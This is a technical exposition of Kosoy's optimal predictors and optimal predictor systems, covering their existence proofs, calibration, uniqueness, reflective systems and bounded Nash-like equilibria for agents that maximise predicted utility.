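Give $t$ the same sign as $\mathbb{E}[(P-f)S]$ and the size $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[(P - f)S]\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathbb{E}[S^2]\right)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

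An optimal predictor is therefore orthogonal, but with a weaker error bound. If the error in the optimality condition is 0.0001, the bound in the orthogonality condition is on the order of 0.01. The rival $P - tS$ also needs a suitable value of $t$ for each $K$, and a short advice string can supply an approximate one.

Going from orthogonality to optimality loses nothing. For any rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q - f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(P - f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(Q - P)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Q - P)(P - f)]$$

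The last term is small because $Q - P$ is an efficient test function, and the middle term cannot be negative. Therefore, $Q$ cannot beat $P$ by more than a small amount.

Orthogonality also makes these predictors behave like expected values. If $P_1$ is orthogonal for $f_1$ and $P_2$ for $f_2$, then $P_1 + P_2$ is orthogonal for $f_1 + f_2$, because the errors add. Kosoy proves similar rules for conditional probabilities and for products of quantities that are independent in a suitable sense.

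### Time, random bits and advice

A program is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in $K$ and neither the number of random bits it uses nor the length of its advice grows faster than a chosen rate. Advice is a string supplied in advance that may depend on $K$ but not on the question $x$. A uniform predictor uses no advice.

The advice string represents precomputation. A program answers quickly once it has the string, but finding the string may take far longer, and the definition allows strings that no program could compute.

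Allowing more advice admits more candidates for $P$, but also more rivals that $P$ must match. The strongest results therefore concern predictors that use little advice and still match rivals that use more. As a weak example, a uniform $P$ that matches every uniform rival also matches every rival whose advice has at most some fixed length. There are only finitely many such advice strings, and fixing any one of them turns the rival into a uniform program that $P$ already matches.

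Random bits help a predictor no more than the same number of bits of advice, because some fixed string does at least as well as random strings do on average. For the same reason, choosing the advice at random gives a rival predictor no advantage when the target is fixed. However, Kosoy needs random advice for targets that depend on the predictors.

### Which errors count as small

Optimality depends on how a predictor's error behaves as $K$ grows, not on having the smallest possible error at every $K$, because a rival predictor could store the answers to finitely many questions in its code and be perfect on those. Kosoy fixes in advance a class of error functions that count as small. The class must contain the sum of any two of its members and any error smaller than a member, so that proofs can combine errors freely. It must also contain some error that shrinks exponentially in a polynomial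 of $K$, to cover effects such as rounding.

The cryptographic example uses the negligible errors, those that shrink faster than $1/k^d$ for every $d$. The main existence theorems need a more permissive class. They split $K$ into $J$, which describes the size of the problem, and $k$, the computing budget. An error $\varepsilon$ belongs to the class if there are a constant $M$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $J$,

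$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \frac{\varepsilon(J,k)}{k \log k} \le M \log\log p(J)$$

The weights $1/(k \log k)$ shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so an error that stays constant as the budget grows is not in the class. The total weight between $k$ and $k^2$ is about the same for every $k$, so each squaring of the budget counts about equally.

This is useful because no predictor can keep gaining from a larger budget. Suppose its mean squared error starts at 0.25 and never rises as the budget grows. Repeatedly squaring the budget can then reduce the error by 0.01 or more at most 25 times, because squared error cannot go below 0. The same holds for any polynomial increase in the budget. The advantage of having polynomially more time therefore belongs to the class, so the definition can ignore it.

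The drawback is that optimality in this sense guarantees little about accuracy at any particular budget. The class allows a predictor's disadvantage to stay large until the budget reaches about $2^{(\log p(J))^m}$ for some fixed $m$, which grows faster than any polynomial if $m$ is above 1. With $p(J) = 1000$ and $m = 2$, this is about $10^{30}$ steps. Larger errors can also recur at widely spaced budgets.

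### When optimal predictors exist

With this error class, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal predictor if advice of logarithmic length is allowed. Kosoy calls the construction rather trivial. For each $J$ and $k$, the advice is the program, among all those up to the permitted length, that has the smallest mean squared error when run for $k$ steps on questions from $\mathcal{D}^J$. The predictor runs this program on the question for $k$ steps and trims the output to the range of $f$.

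To see why this is optimal, let $Q$ be any other predictor. For some budget $k'$ only polynomially larger than $k$, the code of $Q$ and its advice fit within the permitted length, and $Q$ finishes in time. $Q$ is then one of the candidates for the advice, so the predictor with budget $k'$ is at least as accurate as $Q$ with budget $k$. The predictor with budget $k$ may do worse, but the difference falls within the error class.

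The theorem applies even to functions $f$ that no program can compute, because the advice contains the result of the search. The theorem does not provide a way to find the advice, which may be uncomputable.

A second theorem removes this problem when someone can generate questions together with their answers. Kosoy compares this to an exam in which the examiner also has limited computing power but knows answers that the candidates cannot easily find. In the cryptographic problem, for example, anyone can pick $x$ and $y$, compute $g(x)$, and work out the answer from $x$ and $y$ before hiding $x$. A problem is samplable if an efficient program can produce pairs $(x, t)$ in which $x$ approximately follows $\mathcal{D}$ and $t$ is an approximately unbiased, possibly noisy estimate of $f(x)$.

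The predictor then works as follows, where $\ell$ is about $\log k$:

1. Generate $\ell^4$ pairs $(x_i, t_i)$.
2. Run every program of length up to $\ell$ on every $x_i$ for $k$ steps.
3. Choose the program with the smallest average of $(p_i - t_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is its output on $x_i$.
4. Run that program on the real question for $k$ steps.

Noise in the $t_i$ adds the same amount to every program's expected score, so it does not change which program is best on average. A program could still score well by luck, but the chance that its score is off by more than $1/\ell$ falls like $2^{-c\ell^2}$ for some constant $c$, while the number of programs grows only like $2^{\ell}$. So with high probability, no program's score is off by more than that. This is a standard argument in statistical learning theory, with the set of all short programs as the set of hypotheses.

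The search takes polynomial time because there are only polynomially many programs of logarithmic length. The theorem shows that an optimal predictor exists, but this search is far too slow to use. For $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\ell$ is 19, so the predictor runs about a million programs on 130,321 samples each, for up to a million steps per sample. That is about $10^{17}$ steps in all, and the tolerance $1/\ell$ is still about 0.05.

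In return, it gives a predictor that needs only the sampler's advice. If the sampler is uniform, the predictor is too, and it still matches competing predictors that have logarithmic advice.

Some problems have no uniform optimal predictor. Suppose every question from $\mathcal{D}^K$ has the same answer, either 0 or 1, which depends only on $K$. An optimal predictor must do almost as well as both the program that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1. For each $K$ one of these programs is exactly right, so the predictor must be almost exactly right too. If the sequence of answers is too hard to compute efficiently, no uniform program can achieve this. Kosoy's results show that a standard NP-complete problem, adapted to random questions, has an optimal predictor with logarithmic advice and is unlikely to have one without advice. The paper left open whether a fixed number of bits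 of advice would be enough.

### Calibration

If you give 60 people a 70 to 80 per cent chance of being married, about 42 to 48 of them should be married. Optimal predictors have this property, called calibration, provided that they may use enough advice for the chosen error class. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a prediction falls between $a$ and $b$. Among the questions where it does, the average of $f$ lies between

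$$a - \sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad b + \sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$$

for some small error $\varepsilon$. Suppose the predictions in this range were too high by $\delta$ on average. A rival could copy $P$ but subtract $\delta$ from every prediction in the range, which would lower the mean squared error by $\alpha\delta^2$. Since $P$ is optimal, $\alpha\delta^2$ must be small.

Calibration is less reliable in ranges that contain few predictions. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a range that contains a quarter of the predictions can be off by 0.02, and a range that contains a hundredth can be off by 0.1. A calibrated predictor is also not necessarily optimal. For example, the predictor that assigns 22% to every number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't use the easy test for multiples of 7.

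### Uniqueness, and questions that never come up

Two optimal predictors for the same problem need not be identical, since we could change one on a few questions without affecting its average error much. Kosoy shows that they must nearly agree on average. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are both orthogonal, and use their difference as a test function on each of them. Both $\mathbb{E}[(P-f)(P-Q)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)(P-Q)]$ are then small. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]$, which must be small as well. (The proof also assumes that very long questions are rare.)

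The average is over $\mathcal{D}$, so the theorem allows the two predictors to disagree completely on questions that $\mathcal{D}$ never produces. This is a problem for "what if" questions, where the condition may be false. A predictor for $f$ on the assumption that $x$ belongs to some set $L$ only has to be accurate on questions in $L$, and the basic theorem does not constrain its output outside $L$.

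Kosoy proves a stronger result for conditions that are hard to predict. If an optimal predictor of whether $x$ is in $L$ never gives a probability far below the overall frequency of $L$, then any two optimal predictors for $f$ given $L$ nearly agree on average over all questions, including those outside $L$. If they disagreed mainly outside $L$, a large disagreement would be evidence that $x$ is not in $L$, and an efficient program could use it to predict membership better than the optimal predictor does. For example, if an efficient algorithm computes $f$ correctly for every $x$ in $L$, an optimal predictor for $f$ given $L$ gives approximately the same values as that algorithm even outside $L$.

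## The consistency condition for predictors that depend on one another

Row and Column have to predict quantities that can depend on which predictors they use, unlike whether a number is prime. For example, the value of H to Column is the probability that Row plays T. Row chooses by consulting its own predictor, so replacing that predictor can change the right answers to Column's questions. Kosoy extended the theory to such cases in *Reflection with optimal predictors*, which defines what it means for a collection of predictors to be optimal together and proves that such collections exist.

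### Reflective systems

A reflective system is a collection of quantities to predict, each of which may depend on the programs of the predictors for the whole collection. It has three parts:

- an index set $\Sigma$, with one index $n$ for each quantity;
- for each $n$ and each problem size $J$, a probability distribution $\mu_n^J$ over questions;
- for each $n$, a function $f_n(x, \pi)$ with values between 0 and 1, which gives the correct answer to question $x$ when $\pi$ is the list of all the predictors' programs.

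The list $\pi$ has an entry for every index, problem size and computing budget $k$. Each entry contains a program, with its advice filled in, and the number of coins the program flips.

In the running game, there is one index per player. A question for Row specifies one of Row's actions. The function $f_{\text{Row}}$ takes Column's programs from $\pi$, determines what Column would do with them, and returns Row's payoff. In general, $f_n$ can depend on a program's code as well as its output, and it need not be computable. The index set may be infinite. Kosoy also expects reflective systems to matter for Vingean reflection, in which an agent reasons about its own successors, and each successor has its own index.

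The functions $f_n$ must be continuous in $\pi$, meaning that for any question and any tolerance, finitely many entries of $\pi$ determine the answer to within that tolerance. A continuous $f_n$ can still jump from 0 to 1 when a single program changes, because programs are either the same or different, with no notion of closeness between them. Continuity therefore allows Row to switch from H to T after a tiny change in its estimate.

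The requirement excludes answers that depend on infinitely many programs at once. Suppose there are infinitely many predictors, and the $n$-th quantity is 1 if every later predictor gives an estimate below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If the $n$-th quantity were 1, all later estimates would be below 1/2. The next quantity would then also be 1, and an accurate estimate of it would be above 1/2, which is a contradiction. So every quantity must be 0. But then every accurate estimate would be below 1/2, which would make every quantity 1. Randomising the estimates independently does not help, because the chance that all later estimates are below 1/2 is either 0 for every $n$ or close to 1 for large $n$, and both cases lead to a contradiction.

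### What the condition holds fixed

Let $P$ be a collection of predictors, one for each index. Their advice may be random, in which case each predictor draws its advice independently of the others, with a separate draw for each problem size and budget. Write $P[a]$ for the list of programs that results from a particular set of draws $a$. The $n$-th target is the average answer over these draws:

$$f_n[P](x) = \mathbb{E}_a\left[f_n(x, P[a])\right]$$

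The collection is an optimal predictor system if, for every index $n$ and every efficient rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P_n(x) - f_n[P](x))^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[(Q(x) - f_n[P](x))^2\right] + \varepsilon(J,k)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is asymptotically small. In other words, each $P_n$ is an optimal predictor for $f_n[P]$. The rival's estimates appear on the right-hand side, but the target there is still $f_n[P]$. Nobody recomputes it with $Q$ in place of $P_n$, even if $f_n$ depends on the $n$-th predictor itself.

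Suppose a traffic office publishes a forecast of the delay on a bridge, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecast is above 1/2, drivers avoid the bridge and the delay is 0.2. Otherwise they crowd onto it and the delay is 0.8. If the office always forecasts 0.3, the delay is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.25. A rival forecast of 0.7 that drivers never see has a squared error of only 0.01, so the office's forecast is not optimal. If the office had published 0.7, the delay would have been 0.2 and the error 0.25 again, but the definition compares both forecasts with the delay that followed the office's actual forecast.

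If the office picks 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the average delay is 0.5. Either forecast has a squared error of 0.0001 against that average, so no rival can improve on the office by more than 0.0001.

### Comparison with Nash equilibrium

An optimal predictor system resembles a Nash equilibrium among the predictors. Programs are the pure strategies, random advice is a mixed strategy, and the payoff is accuracy. No predictor can gain more than a small amount by switching programs while the others keep theirs. The advice strings are drawn independently, as players' strategies are in a Nash equilibrium, so Column's predictor can depend on the probability that Row draws each string but not on the string Row has drawn.

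The resemblance ends when a predictor affects its own target. A player in a game who considers deviating takes every consequence into account, but a predictor in the traffic office's position is not rewarded for publishing a forecast that would make the delay easier to predict. Fallenstein and colleagues built the same separation into their finite game for oracle queries, where each player's payoff depends on a copy's action instead of its own.

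The predictors are also judged only on accuracy, regardless of how well their agents do in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a predictor that correctly forecasts a long sentence does as well as one that correctly forecasts a short one. Any link between optimal predictors and good strategies has to come from how the agents use the estimates.

### Why choosing the best program is not enough

For a single predictor, Kosoy proved existence by taking the most accurate short program as the advice. This works because the target doesn't change during the search, but in the running game it does. Suppose each player has only two candidate programs, each built around a fixed estimate of the chance that the opponent plays H.

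| Program | Estimated chance of H | Value of H | Value of T | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Row) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | H |
| B (Row) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.335 | T |
| C (Column) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | T |
| D (Column) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | H |

If Row uses A, it always plays H, so C is more accurate than D. Column then uses C and always plays T, which makes B more accurate than A. With B, Row always plays T, so D is more accurate than C. With D, Column always plays H, so A is again more accurate than B. None of the four pairs of programs is consistent, because each improvement in one predictor changes the other's target.

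Kosoy's other existence theorem for single predictors relies on practice questions that come with answers. Here, the answer to a practice question for Row depends on what Column's predictor does. Row's predictor would have to run Column's predictor to produce that answer, and Column's predictor would have to run Row's for the same reason.

### Mixing programs restores consistency

Now let the advice be random. Row uses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, so it plays H with probability $p$. Column uses D with probability $q$ and C otherwise, so it plays H with probability $q$.

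If one of Row's programs estimates Column's chance of playing H as $a$, its errors on Row's two questions are $a - q$ and $-(a-q)/2$, so its mean squared error is $\tfrac{5}{8}(a-q)^2$. A is more accurate than B exactly when $q$ is above 0.335. For Column, an estimate $b$ has a mean squared error of $(b-p)^2$, so C is more accurate than D when $p$ is above 0.5.

A random choice between two programs is optimal only if they are equally accurate. That requires $q = 0.335$ and $p = 0.5$. At these values, both of Row's programs are wrong about $q$ by 0.005, and both of Column's are wrong about $p$ by 0.01. No other mixture is consistent. The value of $q$ differs from the equilibrium value of 1/3 only because Row had just two estimates to choose from.

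The general proof does the same for every index, problem size and budget at once:

1. For budget $k$, take the first $k$ binary strings as the possible advice. For a budget of a million, these are strings of up to 19 bits.
2. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all ways to assign one probability distribution over these strings to every combination of $n$, $J$ and $k$. We can average two assignments entry by entry, so $\Delta$ is convex. It is compact because it is a product of compact sets.
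3. Turn an assignment $\theta$ into predictors. The predictor with budget $k$ draws a string from its distribution, treats the string as a program, and runs it on the question for $k$ steps with $k$ coin flips. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* introduced the notation for running a string as a program for a fixed time.
4. For each $n$, $J$ and $k$, compute the expected squared error that any alternative distribution $\zeta$ would have if $\theta$ determined the target.
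5. Let $\kappa(\theta)$ be the set of assignments that minimise this error for every $n$, $J$ and $k$.

In symbols, the error in step 4 is

$$\operatorname{err}_n^{J,k}(\theta, \zeta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(w(x) - f_n(x, \pi_\theta))^2\right]$$

where $w$ is a program drawn from $\zeta$, $x$ is a question, and $\pi_\theta$ is a list of programs drawn from $\theta$ independently of $w$. The independence keeps a rival from influencing the target.

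The map $\kappa$ has a fixed point if it meets the conditions of the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, which extends Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions. For fixed $\theta$, the error of a mixture is the weighted average of the errors of its programs, so a mixture has the smallest possible error exactly when it uses only the most accurate programs. Mixing two such mixtures gives another mixture of the most accurate programs, so $\kappa(\theta)$ is convex. It is also nonempty, because each budget has finitely many candidate programs, so at least one is the most accurate.

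The last condition is that $\kappa$ has a closed graph, which follows if the error is continuous in $\theta$ and $\zeta$. Finitely many programs almost determine each answer, so a small change in their probabilities can change the answer's expected value only slightly. This argument is enough for any finite set of questions. If there are infinitely many, we can choose a finite set that has almost all the probability, so the other questions hardly affect the average.

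The theorem therefore gives an assignment $\sigma$ that belongs to $\kappa(\sigma)$. Every string a predictor might draw is then among the most accurate for the targets that $\sigma$ produces.

### From the fixed point to optimal predictors

Two gaps remain. First, step 4 scores predictors against $f_n(x, \pi_\sigma)$, which changes with the other predictors' draws, while the definition uses the average $f_n[P](x)$. The predictions we are comparing do not depend on those draws, so the draws add the same variance to every expected squared error, and it cancels when we compare $P_n$ with a rival. In the running game, any one draw makes Column play H or T for certain, but the best estimate for Row is still the probability $q$.

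Second, a rival may need more than $k$ steps, or its code may not be among the first $k$ strings. A budget only polynomially larger than the rival's is enough to solve both problems and make the rival one of the candidates. From that budget on, $P_n$ is at least as accurate as the rival. The target does not depend on the budget of the predictor we are scoring, so we can now treat it as fixed and reuse the argument for single predictors. Polynomially more time improves accuracy only by an amount within the error class.

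Every reflective system has an optimal predictor system with random advice of logarithmic length. The original version of this existence theorem uses an error class slightly more permissive than the one for single predictors. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* uses a smaller class for which the same existence theorems hold.

As with reflective oracles, the fixed-point argument gives no method for finding the solution, so the theorem does not show how Row and Column would get their advice.

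### Random advice and coin flips

The advice has to be random even though the predictors can already flip coins, because a program that flips a coin to choose between programs A and B is a third program with its own code. That code may be too long for the budget, and a target that depends on code may treat the third program differently from either A or B. Distributions over advice strings can combine A and B in any proportion without needing a new program, which makes $\Delta$ convex.

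Random advice is unnecessary for a fixed target, since the best single string does at least as well. But if Row kept only program A in the running game, it would always play H, and Column's predictor would no longer be optimal.

Kosoy observes that deterministic advice of polynomial length can also replace random advice of logarithmic length, with a small rounding error. For a budget of a million, the advice could be a table of a million probabilities, and the predictor could use coin flips to draw a string from it. The theorem proves that random advice always works, but not that short deterministic advice must fail whenever predictors depend on one another.

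Random advice has surprisingly little effect on the predictions. Fix the targets of an optimal system and let $P_n(x;a)$ and $P_n(x;a')$ be the $n$-th predictor's estimates with two independent draws of advice. Two optimal predictors for the same target must nearly agree on average, and we can apply this result to one predictor with two separate draws. Thus

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P_n(x;a) - P_n(x;a'))^2\right]$$

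is asymptotically small. The small example shows the same pattern. A and B differ by only 0.01 in their estimates of $q$, but A makes Row play H and B makes Row play T. Random advice matters here because a maximiser turns tiny differences between estimates into different actions.

### When deterministic advice suffices

If the targets barely respond to tiny differences between predictions, it should not matter which advice string a predictor draws. Kosoy's second existence theorem makes this precise for systems with finitely many indices. It assumes that the targets depend on the predictors' outputs and not otherwise on their code, and that they satisfy a Hölder condition, which limits how much a target can change when the predictions change:

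$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(f_n(x,\pi) - f_n(x,\tilde\pi))^2\right] \le c\, D(\pi,\tilde\pi)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D(\pi, \tilde\pi)$ is the mean squared difference between the predictions of $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$, $c$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Suppose $c = 1$ and the predictions change by 0.01, so $D = 0.0001$. The targets can then change by at most 0.01 in root mean square if $\alpha = 1$, and by at most 0.1 if $\alpha = 1/2$.

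Maximisers do not satisfy this condition. If one of Row's estimates of $q$ is just above 1/3 and another is just below, Row plays H with one and T with the other, however close both are to 1/3. Column's targets then change by 1 while $D$ is almost 0, so no choice of $c$ and $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.

The average in $D$ covers questions, predictors and budgets. Averaging over budgets is necessary because an optimal predictor may do badly at any particular budget. If Column's target depended on Row's predictor at just one budget, that might be a budget at which the predictor is wrong. Kosoy's average covers budgets up to

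$$2^{(\log J)^{\phi(J)}}$$

where $\phi(J)$ grows without limit, and gives budget $k$ a weight roughly proportional to $1/(k \log k)$. With these weights, budgets up to $2^{(\log J)^m}$ receive a share of about $m/\phi(J)$. If $\phi(J) = 20$, budgets up to $2^{(\log J)^2}$ receive about a tenth of the weight. For any fixed $m$, this share tends to 0 as $J$ grows.

The proof starts with a random-advice system $R$ from the general theorem. It holds the targets $f_n[R]$ fixed and, for each index $n$, replaces the random advice with the single best string in its distribution to get a predictor $P_n$. Both $P_n$ and $R_n$ are optimal for $f_n[R]$, so they nearly agree on average by the uniqueness theorem for single predictors. The Hölder condition then implies that $f_n[P]$ is close to $f_n[R]$.

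We still need to show that a predictor that is optimal for the old target remains nearly optimal for the new one. Write $f$ for $f_n[R]$ and $g$ for $f_n[P]$. For any rival $Q$, replacing $f$ with $g$ changes the difference between the mean squared errors of $P_n$ and $Q$ by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)(P_n-Q)\right]$$

If $\eta$ is the mean squared difference between the two targets, this is at most $2\sqrt{\eta}$, because the predictions lie between 0 and 1. The new collection is therefore an optimal predictor system with deterministic advice.

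The error bound gets much weaker over the course of the argument. Suppose $R$ has an optimality error of $10^{-8}$, and set $\alpha$ and all the constants in the bounds to 1. Uniqueness then limits the mean squared difference between $P_n$ and $R_n$ to about $10^{-4}$. The targets may differ by the same amount, so a rival could beat $P_n$ by up to about 0.02. With $\alpha = 1/2$, this 0.02 rises to about 0.2. These errors still vanish asymptotically, but the deterministic system may need far larger budgets to achieve the same guarantee.

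*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* relaxes the condition by letting $c$ grow slowly with $J$ and adding a small error term. This allows softmax agents whose temperature does not fall too quickly.

### One reflective system can have several solutions

The uniqueness theorem compares predictors for the same target. It does not imply that a reflective system has only one optimal predictor system, because different predictor systems can produce different targets.

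In the earlier example, two drivers each choose a side of the road and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If both predictors assign 1 to driving on the left and 0 to driving on the right, both drivers keep left because they are maximisers, and the predictions are exactly correct. If the predictors swap the two values, both drivers keep right, and the predictions are again exactly correct. Within each system, any other optimal predictor must give nearly the same values. The theorem does not apply across the two systems, since the value of driving on the left is 1 in one and 0 in the other.

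There are many more solutions if each question includes a road number. Both drivers could keep left on even-numbered roads and right on odd-numbered ones, and predictors that use this rule would be accurate. The same is true of any other rule that the predictors can compute efficiently.

This freedom remains even when the targets are smooth. Let $q$ be the predicted chance that the other driver keeps left, and suppose each driver keeps left with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. This function satisfies the Hölder condition with $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 9/4$. Accurate predictions require $q = 3q^2 - 2q^3$, whose solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1.

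There is only one solution, up to a small average difference, if changes in the predictions always produce smaller changes in the targets. To see why, let $P$ and $P'$ be two optimal systems for the same reflective system. Since the errors of $P_n$ and $P'_n$ are both orthogonal to $P_n - P'_n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P_n - P'_n)^2\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(f_n[P] - f_n[P'])(P_n - P'_n)\right]$$

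The predictions therefore cannot differ much more than the targets do. If the Hölder condition holds with $\alpha = 1$ and $c < 1$, and $D$ uses the same average for every target, the targets must differ by less than the predictions. Both bounds can hold only if the two systems nearly agree. For example, if each driver kept left with probability $1/4 + q/2$, then $c$ would be 1/4 and the only solution would be $q = 1/2$.

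Without such a condition, Kosoy's existence theorems do not determine which system the agents will use. If the two drivers have predictors from different systems, they can crash, just as they can with different reflective oracles. Each predictor is optimal within its own system, but the two together do not form an optimal predictor system, because each assigns a value of 1 to an action that yields 0.

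## Agents that maximise predicted utility

Accurate estimates can still lead to bad choices, because an error of 0.01 is enough to switch Row from H to T. But *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, which Kosoy posted in December 2015, shows that maximisers lose very little from such errors. If every agent takes the action that has the highest utility according to its own optimal predictor, no agent can gain more than an asymptotically small amount from any efficient change of strategy.

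### Distributional games

The guarantees for optimal predictors are averages over many questions, so the agents need a family of games. A distributional game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, and a probability distribution $\mu^J$ over strings $x$ for each problem size $J$. Each player's utility function $u_i$ gives a payoff between 0 and 1 for every combination of $x$ and the players' actions.

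Each $x$ therefore determines the payoffs of a normal-form game whose players and actions don't depend on $x$. We can also treat the whole family of games as one large game, in which a strategy assigns an action to every $x$ and a player's payoff is its average utility over $\mu^J$.

Every player sees $x$ but may not have time to work out the payoffs. Suppose $x$ contains a puzzle whose answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and no program within the players' budgets can predict the answer better than chance. If the answer is 0, Row and Column play the running game. If it is 1, they play the same game with Row's two prizes swapped, so that Row gets 1/2 for matching on H and 1 for matching on T.

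A player who could solve the puzzle would calculate that Column's equilibrium probability of H is 1/3 in one game and 2/3 in the other. A match on either action is worth 3/4 to Row on average, so if Column plays H with probability $q$, H is worth $\tfrac{3}{4}q$ to Row and T is worth $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-q)$. These values are equal only when $q = 1/2$. Column still wants to differ from Row, which gives $p = 1/2$. This is the right equilibrium for players who can't tell the games apart, although neither game has it on its own.

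Row gets 3/8 on average. With unlimited computing power, Row could play H whenever the answer is 0 and T whenever it is 1, and get 1/2. A bounded equilibrium allows this possible gain of 1/8 because no efficient strategy can obtain it.

### What each predictor estimates

A question for player $i$'s predictor consists of a string $x$ and an action $a$. To find the correct answer, we have to know what the other players will do. Player $j$ takes the action with the highest estimate from its own predictor and splits ties evenly. Averaging over the predictor's coin flips, random advice and computing budget gives a mixed strategy $s_j(x)$. The target for player $i$ is then

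$$f_i(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(x;\, a,\, s_{-i}(x))\right]$$

This is the causal counterfactual of $a$. In the running game, Row's target for H is $q$, the probability that Column's predictor leads Column to play H.

Player $i$'s own predictor does not appear in the formula. The dependence is circular through the other players, because Row's target depends on Column's predictor and Column's target depends on Row's. This makes a game simpler than the bridge example, where the traffic office's forecast changed the delay it was forecasting. If Row alone switched to a different predictor and acted on it, Row's target would stay the same, as it does when the definition compares rival predictors.

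The budgets have an upper limit for each $J$, so each target depends on finitely many programs and the existence theorem for optimal predictor systems applies.

### Values for actions that nobody takes

The questions pair each $x$ with every available action equally often, regardless of which actions the player takes. To see why this matters, suppose Column plays H with probability 0.2, so that H is worth 0.2 to Row and T is worth 0.4. A predictor that estimates 0.2 for H and 0 for T makes Row always play H. If the questions covered only the actions Row takes, this predictor would have a perfect record. (An untested belief of this kind also drives the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes \$5 when it could have had \$10.)

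When actions are chosen uniformly, half the questions are about T, and the predictor's mean squared error is $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$. Another predictor that estimates 0.4 for T has no error, so the first is not optimal.

The guarantee for each action gets weaker as the number of actions grows. If a predictor's mean squared error over all questions is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, its error on any one action is within $|A_i|\varepsilon$ of the best possible, because another predictor could use the same estimates for all the other actions and improve only on that one. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.0002 with two actions and 0.01 with a hundred.

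### Why the highest estimate is good enough

Kosoy starts with a single agent. Let $f_a(x)$ be the true expected utility of action $a$ and $P_a(x)$ its optimal prediction. Let $M$ be the policy that takes the action with the highest prediction, and let $B$ be any efficient rival policy, which may use random advice of its own. The proof has three steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_M] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[P_M] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[P_B] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[f_B]$$

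1. The true utility of the maximiser's action is, on average, close to its predicted utility.
2. Its predicted utility is at least that of the rival's action, because $M$ always picks the highest prediction.
3. The predicted utility of the rival's action is, on average, close to its true utility.

Orthogonality justifies both approximations. As Kosoy showed for optimal predictors in general, no efficient test can find a pattern in their errors. For any efficient policy $B$, we can write

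$$\mathbb{E}[P_B - f_B] = \sum_a \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{B(x) = a\}\,(P_a(x) - f_a(x))\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{B(x)=a\}$, which is 1 when $B$ chooses $a$ and 0 otherwise, is an efficient test because a program can run $B$ and check its choice. Each term in the sum is therefore small. The same argument works for $M$, because a program can run the predictor on every action and compare the results.

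The approximation for $M$ holds even though choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5 and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or too low. The highest estimate is then almost always 0.6, but the action is still worth only 0.5. An optimal predictor can't have this flaw, because another predictor could be more accurate by subtracting 0.1 from whichever estimate $M$ is about to act on.

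The approximation for $B$ covers policies that recognise good actions without estimating their values. If winning the licence-plate bet is worth 1, losing 0 and declining 1/11, an agent whose predictor gives every candidate number a 22% chance of being prime accepts every bet and gets 0.22 on average. A rival that declines multiples of 7 gets about 0.233. The agent's predictor would assign the rival's choices an average value of only about 0.20, so the rival has exposed a pattern in the predictor's errors that anyone could use to build a better one.

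We can also bound the rival policy's gain. Let $\Delta = \mathbb{E}[P_B - f_B]$, and suppose $P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. We can apply the argument that optimality implies orthogonality to a rival predictor that adjusts only the estimate for the action $B$ chooses. This gives $|\Delta| \le \sqrt{|A|\varepsilon}$, where the factor $|A|$ appears because only one question in $|A|$ is about that action. With one such error for $M$ and one for $B$, the rival policy gains at most $2\sqrt{|A|\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is about 0.03 with two actions and 0.2 with a hundred. With 2,500 actions it is 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

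### Several players

The result extends to several players because each target already holds the others' behaviour fixed. For player $i$, an optimal predictor system supplies optimal predictions of $f_i(x,a)$, just as if the other players were an ordinary part of the environment. The one-agent theorem then applies to each player separately. If $s$ is the strategy profile that the maximisers play and $B$ is an efficient deviation for player $i$, then

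$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(x; s(x))\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(x; B(x), s_{-i}(x))\right] - \varepsilon_i(J)$$

where $\varepsilon_i(J)$ tends to 0 as $J$ grows. This is the Nash condition with a small allowed gain, an average over $x$, and a restriction to efficient deviations. Because of the average, a player may still have a better option in some of the games. A deviation that gained 0.1 on one string in a hundred would add only 0.001 to the player's average.

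The deviation must also use fewer resources than the player. Player $i$'s budget is random, with the weights from the deterministic-advice theorem, and ranges up to $2^{(\log J)^{\phi_i(J)}}$, where $\phi_i$ grows without limit. Different players can have different ranges. The theorem covers deviations that run in time polynomial in

$$2^{(\log J)^{\phi_i(J)^{1-c}}}$$

for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. A player whose budget turns out to be smaller than this has no guarantee against the deviation, but the probability of such a budget is only about $\phi_i(J)^{-c}$. Every deviation that runs in polynomial time eventually falls within the limit.

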